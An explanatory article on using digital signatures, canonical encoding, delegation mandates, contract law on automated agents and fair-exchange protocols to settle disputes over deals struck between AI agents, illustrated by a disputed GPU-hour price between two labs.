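# Signed and archived ledger snapshots as evidence of agreements between AI agents or AI labs

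## What non-repudiation means and what a dispute record must prove

Non-repudiation means that a party cannot credibly deny an act, such as sending a message or agreeing to a price, because evidence of the act convinces a third party. Ink signatures, witnesses and notaries provide that evidence for paper documents, while computer networks usually rely on digital signatures, signed receipts and an archive that neither side can secretly change. Two parties who do not trust each other can sign what they agreed, exchange receipts and store both in a ledger snapshot, which is a copy of an ordered record of transactions at one moment. Engineers are now adapting these methods to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to act on someone's behalf. The methods could also be used for agreements between the companies that train the models.

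A non-repudiation service supplies evidence that someone can store and later show to a third party. Despite its name, it does not stop anyone from denying anything, as Shirey (2007) notes in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1997), adds the condition that nobody can resolve a dispute unless the parties recorded the evidence beforehand. The International Telecommunication Union approved the identical text as ITU's *Information technology* (1996) and lists it as still in force. Evidence is needed even when nobody cheats, because a network failure halfway through an exchange can leave two honest parties with different views of what happened, as Onieva, Zhou and Lopez point out in *Multi-Party Non-Repudiation*.

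### A disputed price

Suppose an agent run by Lab A buys 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor) from an agent run by Lab B. The agents agree on $2.10 per GPU-hour, or $21,000 in total, and no employee of either lab watches the negotiation. Some weeks later, Lab B bills Lab A for $26,000 and says the price was $2.60.

Each lab has a log of the conversation on its own servers, and the two logs don't match. Each lab could have edited its own log, so an arbitrator has no reason to prefer either. The outcome of the $5,000 dispute therefore depends on whether Lab A kept any evidence that it could not have made by itself.

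### Hashes, shared keys and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. If someone changes "$2.10" to "$2.60" in a long contract, the hash changes. NIST, the US standards institute, expects an approved hash function to have two properties, which its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) defines. The function should be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a hash chosen in advance. It should also be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Contracts depend heavily on collision resistance, because without it Lab B could prepare two orders with the same hash, get a signature on the order at $2.10 and later present the order at $2.60 with that signature.

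A hash alone does not prove who wrote a text. Anyone who alters the data can compute a new hash to match, so a draft revision of NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards* advises against relying only on a hash where someone might tamper with the data.

One remedy is a message authentication code, or MAC, which is a tag that a party computes from the text and a secret key that both sides hold. Suppose the two labs share such a key, and Lab A receives an offer at $2.10 with a correct tag. Lab A knows that it did not write the offer and that only Lab B also has the key, so it can conclude that the offer came from Lab B. The arbitrator cannot draw the same conclusion, because Lab A could have computed the tag itself. Lab B can likewise compute a correct tag for a version with a price of $2.60, so the labs can present contradictory contracts that both have valid tags.

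Designers of agent systems sometimes accept this weakness for speed. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks whether an AI agent may take an action. The gateway uses a shared key so that each decision takes microseconds, but this means it could have made any tag in its own audit record. The record is therefore sufficient proof for the operator, but not for an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator. The paper recommends signatures for anyone who needs to convince such an adjudicator.

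A digital signature works where the MAC fails because making it and checking it take different keys. The signer has a key pair: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. For a message *m*, a hash function *H*, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*, most schemes work like this:

- Signing: *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*))
- Checking: Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *s*) gives "valid" or "invalid"

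Lab A can use Lab B's public key to check a signature but not to create one. Lab A therefore could not, by itself, have made a valid signature under Lab B's key on a text that reads $2.10. The arbitrator can repeat the check without trusting either lab.

Checking a signature mathematically does not establish who owns the key. NIST therefore separates verification, the calculation, from validation, which adds assurance that the named signer owns the key pair and has the private key. Without that assurance, in the standard's example, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. The usual solution is a certificate, in which a trusted authority signs a statement tying a public key to an identity. The authority should also ask for proof that the applicant has the private key. Otherwise, a swindler could have his name tied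 to someone else's public key and claim that person's messages as his own.

According to NIST's guideline, a real determination of non-repudiation is a legal decision in which a signature can be only one element. Shirey distinguishes technical from legal non-repudiation. Technical non-repudiation is the assurance that if a public key validates a signature, the matching private key made it. Legal non-repudiation concerns how well anyone can establish who possessed or controlled that private key. The mathematics behind the technical part is well established, so with AI agents, most of the difficulty is in establishing who possessed or controlled the key.

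### Evidence of origin and evidence of receipt

The recipient of a message holds evidence of origin, which is the sender's signature on the message. The sender holds evidence of receipt, which is the recipient's signature acknowledging it. *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols* (Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou, 2002) requires a protocol to generate both. *Automatic Methods for Analyzing Non-Repudiation Protocols with an Active Intruder* (Klay, Santiago and Vigneron, 2007) defines evidence of origin as protecting the recipient from a dishonest sender, and evidence of receipt as protecting the sender from a dishonest recipient. So each lab has to keep the other lab's signatures. Lab A's own signature on $2.10 is not evidence in Lab A's favor, because Lab A could produce one at any time.

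A receipt is easy to over-read. If Lab A's agent sends an order at $2.10 and Lab B's agent returns a signed receipt, Lab A can prove that the order arrived. It cannot yet prove that Lab B accepted, since people acknowledge letters they disagree with all the time. For acceptance Lab A needs Lab B's signature on the terms themselves. That acceptance is a new message, with Lab B as its sender, and Lab A holds the evidence of its origin. (Either agent might stop once it has the signature it wanted, which is the problem that fair exchange protocols address.)

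The evidence also has to identify the deal. A signature on the words "agreed, $2.10" could apply to many different purchases. Onieva and colleagues say evidence commonly includes the identities of the sender and recipient, the message or its hash, an identifier for the message, the time, and whatever a third party would need to check the signature.

ISO/IEC divides the life of evidence into four phases:

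1. Someone generates it.
2. The parties transfer it, store it and later retrieve it.
3. Someone verifies it.
4. The parties use it to resolve a dispute.

Other authors divide the sequence into more phases, and Shirey reports a version with six. In that version, the holder tests the evidence before storing it, to be sure that it would suffice in a dispute. Without this test, Lab A's agent could file a malformed signature, and Lab A would find out only when the bill arrived. By then, Lab B would have no reason to sign again.

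The standards give the least technical help with dispute resolution. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), the first in the series of standards on mechanisms, covers the phases up to verification and puts arbitration out of scope. Under the older framework, an adjudicator evaluates the evidence and determines whether the disputed event occurred, but this works only if the parties accept the adjudicator's authority. Two labs that have never agreed on an adjudicator may therefore have no one to settle their dispute, even if they hold excellent evidence.

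### What Lab B might deny

Onieva and colleagues name three typical disputes, over whether a party sent a message, whether the other party received it, and whether it arrived before a deadline. A contract adds disputes over its wording and over the signer's authority. In the GPU-hours case, Lab B has these denials to choose from:

- "We did not send that acceptance." Lab A answers with evidence of origin, Lab B's signature on the acceptance. Lab B can still reply that somebody else was using its key.
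- "We did not receive your order." Evidence of receipt answers this, if Lab B's agent ever signed any. If it did not, a delivery service might testify that it tried to deliver the order. In ISO/IEC's framework, an attempted delivery without confirmation leaves the question of receipt undecided.
- "The text was different." The signature covers the hash of the whole text, so it fails on a version with even one altered digit. To get anywhere, Lab B must produce a text at $2.60 that carries Lab A's signature.
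- "The date was different." Perhaps $2.10 was a price for June and the order came in July. A date inside a signed text is only what the signer wrote there, and a signer can write any date. An independent time stamp, in which a third party attests when it received the record, is much better. NIST's guideline gives the example of two wills, where everything depends on which one the dead person signed last.
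- "The signer had no authority." Lab B may concede every byte and say that its agent was never allowed to sell below $2.50. The agent's signature cannot answer that. Lab A needs separate evidence from someone who was entitled to grant the authority.

Lab B can also accept that the agents agreed on $2.10 but claim that they later changed the price. A signature on the original agreement doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show what happened afterwards. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, lists among its non-goals proving that a state is current, because a later event can undo an earlier one, and proving absence, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. If Lab B produces a signed amendment, the order of the two documents decides the case. If it doesn't, Lab A needs an archive that someone can check for completeness to show that no amendment exists,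 since a stronger signature wouldn't prove that.

### Agreed, performed, true

A signature is direct evidence only of what the parties agreed. Whether they performed the agreement and whether their statements were true are separate questions.

Suppose nobody disputes the price, but Lab B supplies 8,000 hours and bills for 10,000. The signed agreement establishes what Lab B owed but doesn't record what the machines did afterwards. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) makes this distinction for agents that accept each other's terms of service. Proof of acceptance is a timestamped acknowledgement of the terms, while proof of adherence is a record, for each later action, of the reasoning behind it and the specific clause the agent evaluated. Such a record improves on an acknowledgement alone, though the party whose conduct is in question may be the one writing it.

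*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a stricter standard for records of what agents do. The parties designate which actions count, such as tool calls or messages. For each of these actions, the record must bind the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and the action's place in the session. If any party, including the agent or its operator, later denies or alters any of these, a verifier must reject the altered entry and locate it. The paper leaves open how to build such a system. A record that met this standard would settle much of an argument about performance if the inputs and outputs it captured were relevant to the hours supplied.

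Proving that a record is true is harder still. Lab B might put a valid signature on a usage report that shows 10,000 hours when 2,000 of them never ran. NIST's guideline notes that a MAC does not detect errors that occur before it is generated, and the same is true of signatures. The signature still helps Lab A, because Lab B cannot disown the report later. If Lab A's own measurements or an outside meter show 8,000 hours, the signed report becomes evidence against Lab B.

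### Who stands behind the signature

ISO/IEC uses the term "evidence subject" for the entity whose involvement the evidence establishes. This entity is obvious when two people sign a lease, but the GPU-hours case has several candidates. The agent is the software that negotiated and, in some sense, signed. The operator is whoever runs the agent. The developer is the company that trained the agent's model. A lab is a company that develops models, and it may also run agents, as both labs do here. An agent's operator and developer can be different companies. For example, Lab A could have built its purchasing agent on a model from another company, possibly even Lab B, the seller.

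An AI agent is itself a poor candidate for liability. The law firm FKKS expects in *Agentic AI Part II* that courts will not treat AI agents as independent legal actors, because agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. Existing law does let software form contracts for someone else. Under a US statute discussed in Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a contract cannot be invalidated solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts have room to decide when that attribution is appropriate.

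The UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL, addresses the same difficulty in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national legislation. The model law has one article on attributing the actions of automated systems and another on unexpected actions. In material it prepared on the law, UNCITRAL raises the concern that when a system operates autonomously, it may be hard to explain what it did and to trace the result to the will of a particular party.

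Cryptography does not close that gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates proof that a key's holder made a signature, which is reliably achievable, from proof that humans intended the specific effect, which it calls an open problem. An agent also may not hold its own key. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that deal with each other across organisations, a lower layer of software called the kernel keeps the agent's private key and signs on its behalf, so the agent's own code cannot forge anything. To disown a signature, an agent would have to claim that someone had compromised the kernel. But in the GPU-hours case, the lab whose money is at stake runs the machine under the kernel.

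Even when Lab A shows the arbitrator a valid signature from Lab B's agent, the arbitrator still has to decide whom it binds, because the signer is software that Lab B controls. Lab B could say that its agent malfunctioned and that the lab never meant to sell at $2.10. If Lab B can make the agent's key sign anything, a signature that favours Lab B deserves less weight than one that costs it $5,000.

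## Writing the agreement and showing who had authority to sign it

Lab B has less room to argue if the signed text identifies the parties, the deal and the authority behind each agent's signature. For the GPU-hours purchase, both agents could sign a document with these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Format | GPU-hours agreement, version 1 |
| Agreement number | A random 128-bit number, new for this deal |
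| Buyer | Lab A's registered name and its agent's public key |
| Seller | Lab B's registered name and its agent's public key |
| Goods | 10,000 GPU-hours, with the chip model and delivery dates |
| Price | 210 US cents per GPU-hour, 2,100,000 cents in total |
| Other terms | Hash of the standard terms |
| Date | 12 June 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Expiry | The offer lapses at 15:05 UTC unless both agents have signed |
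| Replaces | None |
| Authority | Hash of the document that authorises each agent |
| Arbiter | A named arbitrator and the rules of procedure |

The labs could include the standard terms in full instead of a hash. A hash keeps the document short, but each lab then has to store the terms separately. If the labs later change the price, the amendment should give the original agreement's hash under "Replaces", so that an arbitrator can tell which document came second.

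Dogru (2026), in *Cedulon*, proposes a similar list for trade between agents. Every signed offer must state a description, price, currency, expiry and cancellation condition, along with a hash of the exact data that the seller will deliver. Software must refuse a payment if the offer it names has expired or if the amount or currency differs from the offer's. Cedulon is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. It lets an open offer leave out the payee, which may be harmless in an advertisement but can make the offer useless as evidence.

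### A signature that names no recipient

RSA-CEGD is a 2004 protocol for selling digital goods. Its designers wanted the seller to end up with a receipt and the buyer to end up with the goods and evidence of their origin. That evidence is the seller's signature on a hash of the goods:

EOO = Sign(*sk*<sub>seller</sub>, *H*(goods))

The formula doesn't include the buyer's name or anything specific to the sale. *Cryptanalysis of the RSA-CEGD protocol* (Tapiador, Alcaide and colleagues, 2008) showed that a buyer can therefore pass the goods and the signature to an outsider, who then has the same evidence of origin as a real customer, while the seller has no receipt from the outsider. In the GPU-hours case, if Lab B signs "10,000 GPU-hours at $2.10" without naming Lab A, Lab A could give the signature to another company, which could then demand the same price.

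The missing sale number allows a second attack, this time by the seller. During a sale, the buyer sends an encrypted receipt before getting the key to the goods. If the buyer later refuses to send the receipt in the clear, a third party can help the seller to unlock it. A dishonest seller can exploit this as follows:

1. The seller starts a first sale, collects the encrypted receipt and stops.
2. The same buyer later orders something else. The seller again collects an encrypted receipt and stops.
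3. The seller asks the third party for help with the second sale but submits the saved data from the first.
4. The third party sends the seller what it needs to unlock the first receipt. It sends the buyer a number that leads to the key for the first goods.

The buyer tries this number on the second purchase, where it doesn't work, and has no reason to try it on a sale that failed long ago. The seller now has a valid receipt for goods that the buyer never managed to open. Tapiador and colleagues found that a revised version of the protocol had the same weaknesses.

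A fresh agreement number in every message prevents this kind of substitution and stops either lab from counting one deal twice. Without it, Lab A could present two copies of the same signed acceptance and claim 20,000 hours at $2.10. Dogru requires at least 128 bits of randomness in the number that identifies each payment, which makes an accidental repeat extremely unlikely.

### Why two programs can hash the same agreement differently

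A signature covers bytes, and programs can write the same information as different bytes. For example, these two texts in JSON, a common format for exchanging data, have the same meaning:

`{"price":"2.10","currency":"USD"}`

`{"currency": "USD", "price": "2.10"}`

Two copies of the same agreement will have different hashes if the order of their fields or their spacing differs. If Lab A's program rebuilds the agreement from a database and writes the fields in a new order, Lab B's signature will fail verification on that copy even though nobody has cheated.

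Canonical encoding solves this with rules that allow only one sequence of bytes for each document. RFC 8785, the usual standard for JSON, sorts field names, removes optional spaces and sets one way to write numbers. CBOR, a compact binary format, has a deterministic version that sorts keys and writes every integer in its shortest form. Dogru uses deterministic CBOR for signed offers and receipts, and canonical JSON for documents such as spending policies.

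Both programs also have to choose the same type for each value. Canonical JSON encodes the number 1 and the text "1" differently, so two programs that follow its rules can still get different hashes. Dogru therefore requires amounts to be written as text, in the currency's smallest unit. Missing values need a rule as well, because a field marked as empty and a field left out produce different bytes.

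AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes a way for AI agents to pay on people's behalf, contains a mismatch of this kind. It defines a spending limit as a whole number of cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which look like dollars. A program that accepts only whole numbers would reject the example, and a more lenient one might read the maximum as cents and refuse any purchase above about one dollar.

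Duplicate fields are more dangerous because they can leave a signature valid while the labs read different prices. For example, if the signed text is `{"price":"2.10","price":"2.60"}`, some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. Each lab could then truthfully report that its software verified the signature and found the price it claims. Dogru has software reject such a text before interpreting the fields or checking any signature.

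Even canonical JSON leaves some differences. Unicode, the standard for representing characters, has two ways to write "é", which might appear in a company's name. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, another Internet-Draft, warns that a checker's settings for such characters can change whether it accepts a record. The labs can avoid much of this trouble by storing the exact bytes they signed, as AP2 recommends for disputes, instead of rebuilding the text years later.

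### From a person to an agent's signature

If Lab B denies that its agent had authority to sign, Lab A needs a chain of evidence from a person at Lab B to the agent's key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes such a chain in five layers: a person, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools or services that carry out the action. In a well-designed system, no layer can pass on more authority than it received. A valid credential alone does not prove authority, because an agent whose key works for buying storage may not be allowed to buy GPU-hours.

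A delegation credential is a signed statement that authorises someone to act within stated limits. AP2 calls its credentials mandates. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes authentication standards, in April 2026, as PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reported. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase without a person present would work roughly like this for Lab A:

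1. A purchasing manager approves open mandates, which set conditions for a purchase that the agent has not yet found. They allow 10,000 GPU-hours from Lab B for at most $25,000 and expire in a week. They also contain the agent's public key, so that no other key can use them.
2. The manager gives this approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary software instead of a language model. The trusted surface then signs the mandates.
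3. Lab B signs a checkout for 10,000 hours at $2.10.
4. Lab A's agent signs closed mandates, which authorise this exact purchase. Hashes link them to Lab B's checkout and to the open mandates.
5. Lab B and the payment companies check the signatures and conditions, then return signed receipts that contain hashes of the closed mandates.

AP2 divides the authority between two kinds of mandate. The seller receives a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and the payment companies receive a payment mandate, which contains the spending limit. Lab B would therefore not learn from the mandates that Lab A was willing to pay $25,000. Both mandates contain a hash of the same checkout, so someone can match them in a dispute.

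An operator can also limit how often the agent buys and how much it spends in total. A total budget is harder to enforce than a limit on one purchase because someone has to track what the agent has already spent. The mandate alone can't show an arbitrator whether earlier purchases had used up the budget.

AP2 has some gaps for a deal like this one. It does not yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent, so a sub-agent that negotiated for Lab A would need some other credential. The rules for keeping mandates and resolving disputes are also out of scope. And AP2's mandates authorise only the buyer's agent. The seller signs the checkout, but nothing in AP2 shows who at Lab B allowed its agent to charge $2.10. (Card companies are working on the buyer's side too. EMVCo, the technical body for payment cards, has released a draft framework, and PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets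 Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that it would let card-payment participants see what a consumer authorised an agent to do.)

The labs could add a similar mandate for the seller. But if Lab B keeps the only copy of its agent's instructions, it can write new ones after the dispute starts and include a minimum price of $2.50. The agreement therefore contains a hash of each agent's authorisation. Once both agents have signed that hash, neither lab can substitute another document. The authorisation should include some random data, because Lab A might otherwise guess Lab B's minimum price by hashing the same document with every plausible figure. AP2 requires random data in its hashes for the same reason.

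A hash does not let Lab A check the limit before signing, though. Lab B has a commercial reason to hide its minimum price, and Lab A has a legal reason to want to see it. The labs could give the document to a third party who confirms only that the deal is within the limits, much as AP2's payment companies check a limit that the seller never sees. They could also agree beforehand that hidden limits don't matter.

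### Who signed and who approved

Suppose the arbitrator receives a complete and valid chain for Lab A. The chain provides key-holder non-repudiation because it shows that whoever held the signing key for the mandates authorised up to $25,000, and that whoever held the agent's key signed at $2.10. Intent non-repudiation would require proof that the manager, or at least the agent, meant to make this specific deal. A broad mandate is poor evidence of that, because the manager approved a range of deals before anyone proposed this one.

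The key might not even belong to the manager. AP2 allows two arrangements:

- With a user credential, an outside issuer that the seller trusts vouches for the screen on which the person consents and for the key that signs.
- With a trusted agent provider, the company that supplies the agent obtains the person's consent and signs with its own key. The signature then proves that the company vouches for the consent, and a seller has to decide whether to trust each such company.

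If Lab A supplies its own purchasing agent, the second arrangement amounts to Lab A confirming its own manager's approval. That is enough for Lab B, which only wants to hold Lab A to the deal, but it is much less useful if Lab A later wants to prove what its manager approved.

A name in a signed record has the same limitation. Lab B's server might sign a record that lists the lab's head of sales as the approver. Toraman points out that such a record passes verification even if the named person never had a key. The record can show more only if the approver uses a separate key to sign a decision about this particular action. Even then, it does not establish that the head of sales held the device, read the screen or understood the deal.

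The server's record still has some value, since Lab A can present it as Lab B's own statement that the head of sales approved.

The labs can narrow the gap by asking a person to approve the final text. In AP2's other mode, the user sees and approves the exact purchase, and a seller who is unsure about an open mandate can ask for this confirmation. For example, two labs might require it for deals above $20,000 and let their agents handle smaller ones alone. The approval would be better evidence of intent, but agents that trade at night would have to wait until a person was available.

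### How the law attributes an agent's contract

Contract law can hold Lab B to the price without proof that anyone there intended it. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting in December 2024, without a vote. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but this one addresses Lab B's likely arguments fairly directly. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it.

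Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Lab B uses its agent to sell GPU-hours, so the sale would be attributable to Lab B, even if another company had developed the model. A party cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL explains that it avoided the word "autonomous" because the word might imply that such systems have an independent will.

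Countries can also choose to adopt Article 8, which gives Lab B a narrow defence. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Lab A could not rely on the agent's action if two conditions both held:

- Lab B could not reasonably have expected the action.
- Lab A knew, or should have known, that Lab B did not expect it.

A misplaced decimal point might qualify. If Lab B's agent had offered the hours at $0.21, Lab A should probably have noticed that something was wrong. But a price of $2.10 is only 19% below $2.60 and could easily be a discount, so Lab B would struggle to meet the second condition without other evidence.

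The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a template that US states can enact, provides a similar starting point. In Ohio's version, as Trellis reproduces it, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Other law determines what those terms are. The rule therefore helps Lab A show that a contract exists, but Lab A still needs the signed text to prove the price.

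Businesses can reduce the remaining uncertainty by writing their own attribution rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

The two labs would be safest putting such rules in a master agreement that people sign before the agents start trading, because an agent cannot give itself authority by signing a clause that grants it. The master agreement could list each agent's public key, name the arbiter, and bind each lab to any deal of up to $25,000 signed with those keys, regardless of private instructions. If Lab B then argued that its agent was never allowed to sell below $2.50, Lab A could reply that Lab B had agreed not to rely on limits it hadn't disclosed. Lab B might still claim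 that someone had hijacked the agent, which is harder to judge when Lab B controls the key.

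## Exchanging signatures when neither side wants to sign first

Once the labs have settled the text, one agent has to sign first. Suppose Lab A's agent signs at 14:05 and sends the agreement to Lab B. The offer lapses at 15:05, so Lab B has an hour to watch the market before it answers. If the price of a GPU-hour rises to $2.40, Lab B can ignore the agreement and sell its 10,000 hours elsewhere for $3,000 more. If the price falls to $1.90, Lab B can sign at 15:04 and earn $2,000 more than the market would pay. Lab A has in effect given Lab B a free option, which is a right to make the deal without a duty to.

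Lab B takes the same risk if it signs first. Lab A can then wait for the price to move, or show Lab B's signature to a rival seller and ask for $2.05. Companies often accept this risk and include it in the price. With paper contracts, they can also avoid it by signing at the same table, but messages on a network arrive one at a time. The labs want a fair exchange, in which each lab gets the other's signature or neither gets anything useful.

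### Why two parties cannot manage it alone

Chatterjee and Raman (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing*, credit Even and Yacobi with first showing that no deterministic protocol can guarantee this without a third party that everyone trusts. (A deterministic protocol leaves nothing to chance.) Even and Yacobi published their result in 1980, and Pagnia and Gärtner gave a formal proof for fair exchange in general in 1999. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner outline the argument, which goes roughly like this for the two labs:

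1. Suppose that a fair protocol exists. It has to end, so after some number of messages each lab can work out the other's complete signature.
2. A message gives new information only to the lab that receives it. The labs therefore can't both reach that point with the same message. Say that Lab B gets there first.
3. Lab B now has everything it wants, while Lab A still needs at least one more message from Lab B.
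4. Lab B stops. It has a signature to show an arbitrator and Lab A has none, so the protocol wasn't fair after all.

The argument assumes that the labs don't trust each other, that a signature is worthless until it is complete, and that nobody can cancel it afterwards. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible even in a synchronous system, where messages arrive within a known time, unless there is a participant whom all the others can trust in advance.

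The problem is easy with a third party. Both labs send it their signatures, and it checks them and forwards both. But then every deal has to wait for the third party, and no one can exchange signatures while its servers are down. It also sees every contract. Most later work has tried to give the third party less to do.

### Lodging a key with the third party

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, reduced the third party's work to publishing a short key. Lab A encrypts its message *M*, here a signed order, with a key *K* to get a ciphertext *C*. It also chooses a label *L* that ties the steps together. Kim, Park and Baek, in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*, set out the messages, which are as follows if we leave out some markers of each message's purpose:

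1. Lab A sends Lab B the ciphertext, the label and evidence of origin, Sign(*sk*<sub>A</sub>, *B*, *L*, *C*). Lab B can't read the order yet.
2. Lab B returns evidence of receipt, Sign(*sk*<sub>B</sub>, *A*, *L*, *C*).
3. Lab A lodges the key with the third party, along with its own signature on *B*, *L* and *K*.
4. The third party publishes the key and a confirmation, Sign(*sk*<sub>T</sub>, *A*, *B*, *L*, *K*). Lab B fetches both and decrypts the order.
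5. Lab A fetches the confirmation and files it with Lab B's receipt.

At the end, both labs hold the confirmation. Lab B also holds the order and the evidence of origin, and Lab A holds the evidence of receipt. An arbitrator checks the signatures and checks that *C* decrypts to *M* with the published key.

The labs' signatures cover only a ciphertext, so they prove little until the third party publishes its confirmation of the key, which completes the evidence for both labs at once. Lab B can't open the text if it stops after the first message, and if Lab A stops after the second, it has a receipt for a text that nobody else can open.

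The receipt still doesn't show that Lab B accepts the order, because Lab B signs before it can read the order. To turn the receipt into an acceptance, the labs could first agree on the text. Lab B could then state in its reply that it accepts the agreement with a particular hash, provided that *C* opens to Lab A's signature on that agreement.

Without a deadline, Lab A could lodge the key years later. If Lab B had deleted the ciphertext by then, Lab A would have proof that Lab B received an order that Lab B could no longer read. The third party could accept and display the key only until an agreed time, but Lab A could then lodge it at the last moment and disrupt Lab B's connection until the third party removed the key. Kim and colleagues therefore let Lab B write an earlier deadline into its receipt. For example, the receipt might count only if the third party publishes the key by 15:00,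 while the key stays available until 15:30, so Lab B has at least half an hour to collect it. This works only if everyone's clocks agree, and the paper suggests taking the time from GPS satellites.

Anyone who intercepted the ciphertext can also use the published key to decrypt the order, including a competitor who wants to know Lab B's prices. Kim and colleagues solve this with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard way for two parties to arrive at the same secret. Lab B has a private number *s* and a public number *g<sup>s</sup>* mod *p*. Lab A picks a random number *r*, encrypts the order with a key based on (*g<sup>s</sup>*)<sup>*r*</sup> mod *p*, and lodges only *g<sup>r</sup>* mod *p*. Lab B can derive the same key by raising the published number to the power *s*, but neither the third party nor the competitor can. However, Lab A has to store *r* for as long as it might need to prove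 receipt.

The protocol is fair, but it doesn't remove the free option. Once Lab A has the receipt, it alone decides whether to lodge the key, and it can watch the market until Lab B's deadline before deciding.

### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

Zhou and Gollmann's third party still has to act in every exchange. In an optimistic protocol, it acts only if someone cheats, crashes or gets tired of waiting. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, do this by having each lab first hand over its signature in a form that only the third party can open:

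1. Lab A sends its signature encrypted with the third party's public key. Lab B can check that the ciphertext contains a valid signature on the agreement but can't extract it.
2. Lab B sends its own signature, encrypted in the same way.
3. Lab A sends its ordinary signature.
4. Lab B sends its ordinary signature.

The check in the first two steps is a series of random challenges. With the 40 challenges the paper suggests, a lab that encrypted something other than its signature would pass about once in a trillion attempts. Each check needs only a few kilobytes of data.

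If the exchange stalls, the labs have three ways to end it:

- Lab A can abort if Lab B doesn't send a valid encrypted signature. The third party records the abort and will refuse to open either signature later. If Lab B has already asked it to complete the deal, the third party gives Lab A Lab B's signature instead.
- Lab B can resolve the exchange if Lab A goes silent after the second step. It gives the third party its ordinary signature and Lab A's encrypted one. The third party keeps Lab B's signature for Lab A and opens Lab A's for Lab B.
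- Lab A can resolve the exchange if Lab B goes silent after the third step. The third party opens Lab B's encrypted signature and records that Lab A can no longer abort.

The first request to arrive settles the outcome for both labs. They also end up with ordinary signatures, whereas some earlier protocols could leave one side with only the third party's statement that the other side owed it something.

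This design provides timeliness, meaning that at any point each lab can end the exchange within a finite time without losing fairness. The third party must be honest and must eventually answer. It must also keep records of aborted and completed exchanges, in principle forever, because a late request could otherwise produce a different outcome.

The abort rules are easy to get wrong. Zhou, Deng and Bao (2000), in *Some Remarks on a Fair Exchange Protocol*, found such a mistake in a certified mail protocol that the same three designers had published. If the recipient had already obtained the mail through the third party, a sender who tried to abort was told to resolve the exchange, which required a message the recipient had never sent. The recipient could therefore have the mail while the sender had no receipt. In the repaired version, the third party gives the sender the evidence it already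 has. Shmatikov and Mitchell, in *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol*, used an automated tool to check the designers' contract-signing protocol. They found that a dishonest party could produce inconsistent versions of a contract or replay old messages, and that the protocol could be repaired.

Signatures are also unusually easy to exchange in this way, because the third party can supply a missing one. Pagnia and colleagues call such items generatable. GPU-hours are generatable only if the third party owns a data centre. For the sale itself, the labs could use a payment that the third party can revoke. Under the paper's rule, the owner of a revocable item should send it first, so Lab A would pay first and get its money back if the hours never arrived.

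### Showing the signature to a rival

Suppose Lab A has Lab B's encrypted signature but hasn't yet sent its own ordinary one. Lab A could try to show a rival seller, Lab C, that Lab B is ready to sell at $2.10. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie, in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*, call a protocol abuse-free if neither party can prove to an outsider that it has the power to complete or cancel the contract. They found that every earlier contract-signing protocol failed this test if the outsider could take part while the exchange was running. In the protocol above, for example, Lab A could let Lab C choose the random challenges, so Lab C would know that Lab B's encrypted signature was genuine.

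Their solution uses a private contract signature. Lab B encrypts a number for the third party and then proves that one of these two statements is true, without revealing which:

- The number is 1, and the author of the proof can sign the agreement as Lab B.
- The number is 2, and the author of the proof can sign the agreement as Lab A.

Lab A knows that it didn't write the proof, so it can conclude that the first statement is true. Lab C can't, because Lab A could have written the proof with its own key. A shared-key MAC is poor evidence for an arbitrator for the same reason, but here the ambiguity protects Lab B. Lab B or the third party can later convert the private signature into one that convinces everybody by proving that the number is 1.

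The full protocol again has four messages. The labs exchange private signatures and then convert them, with abort and resolve procedures similar to those of Asokan and colleagues. The protocol needs less computation, but the labs have to use a particular kind of signature instead of the kind they already have. An abort certificate doesn't settle a dispute on its own. If Lab A presents one and Lab B presents the agreement with both labs' own signatures, Garay and colleagues treat the contract as valid, because Lab A must have aborted after signing.

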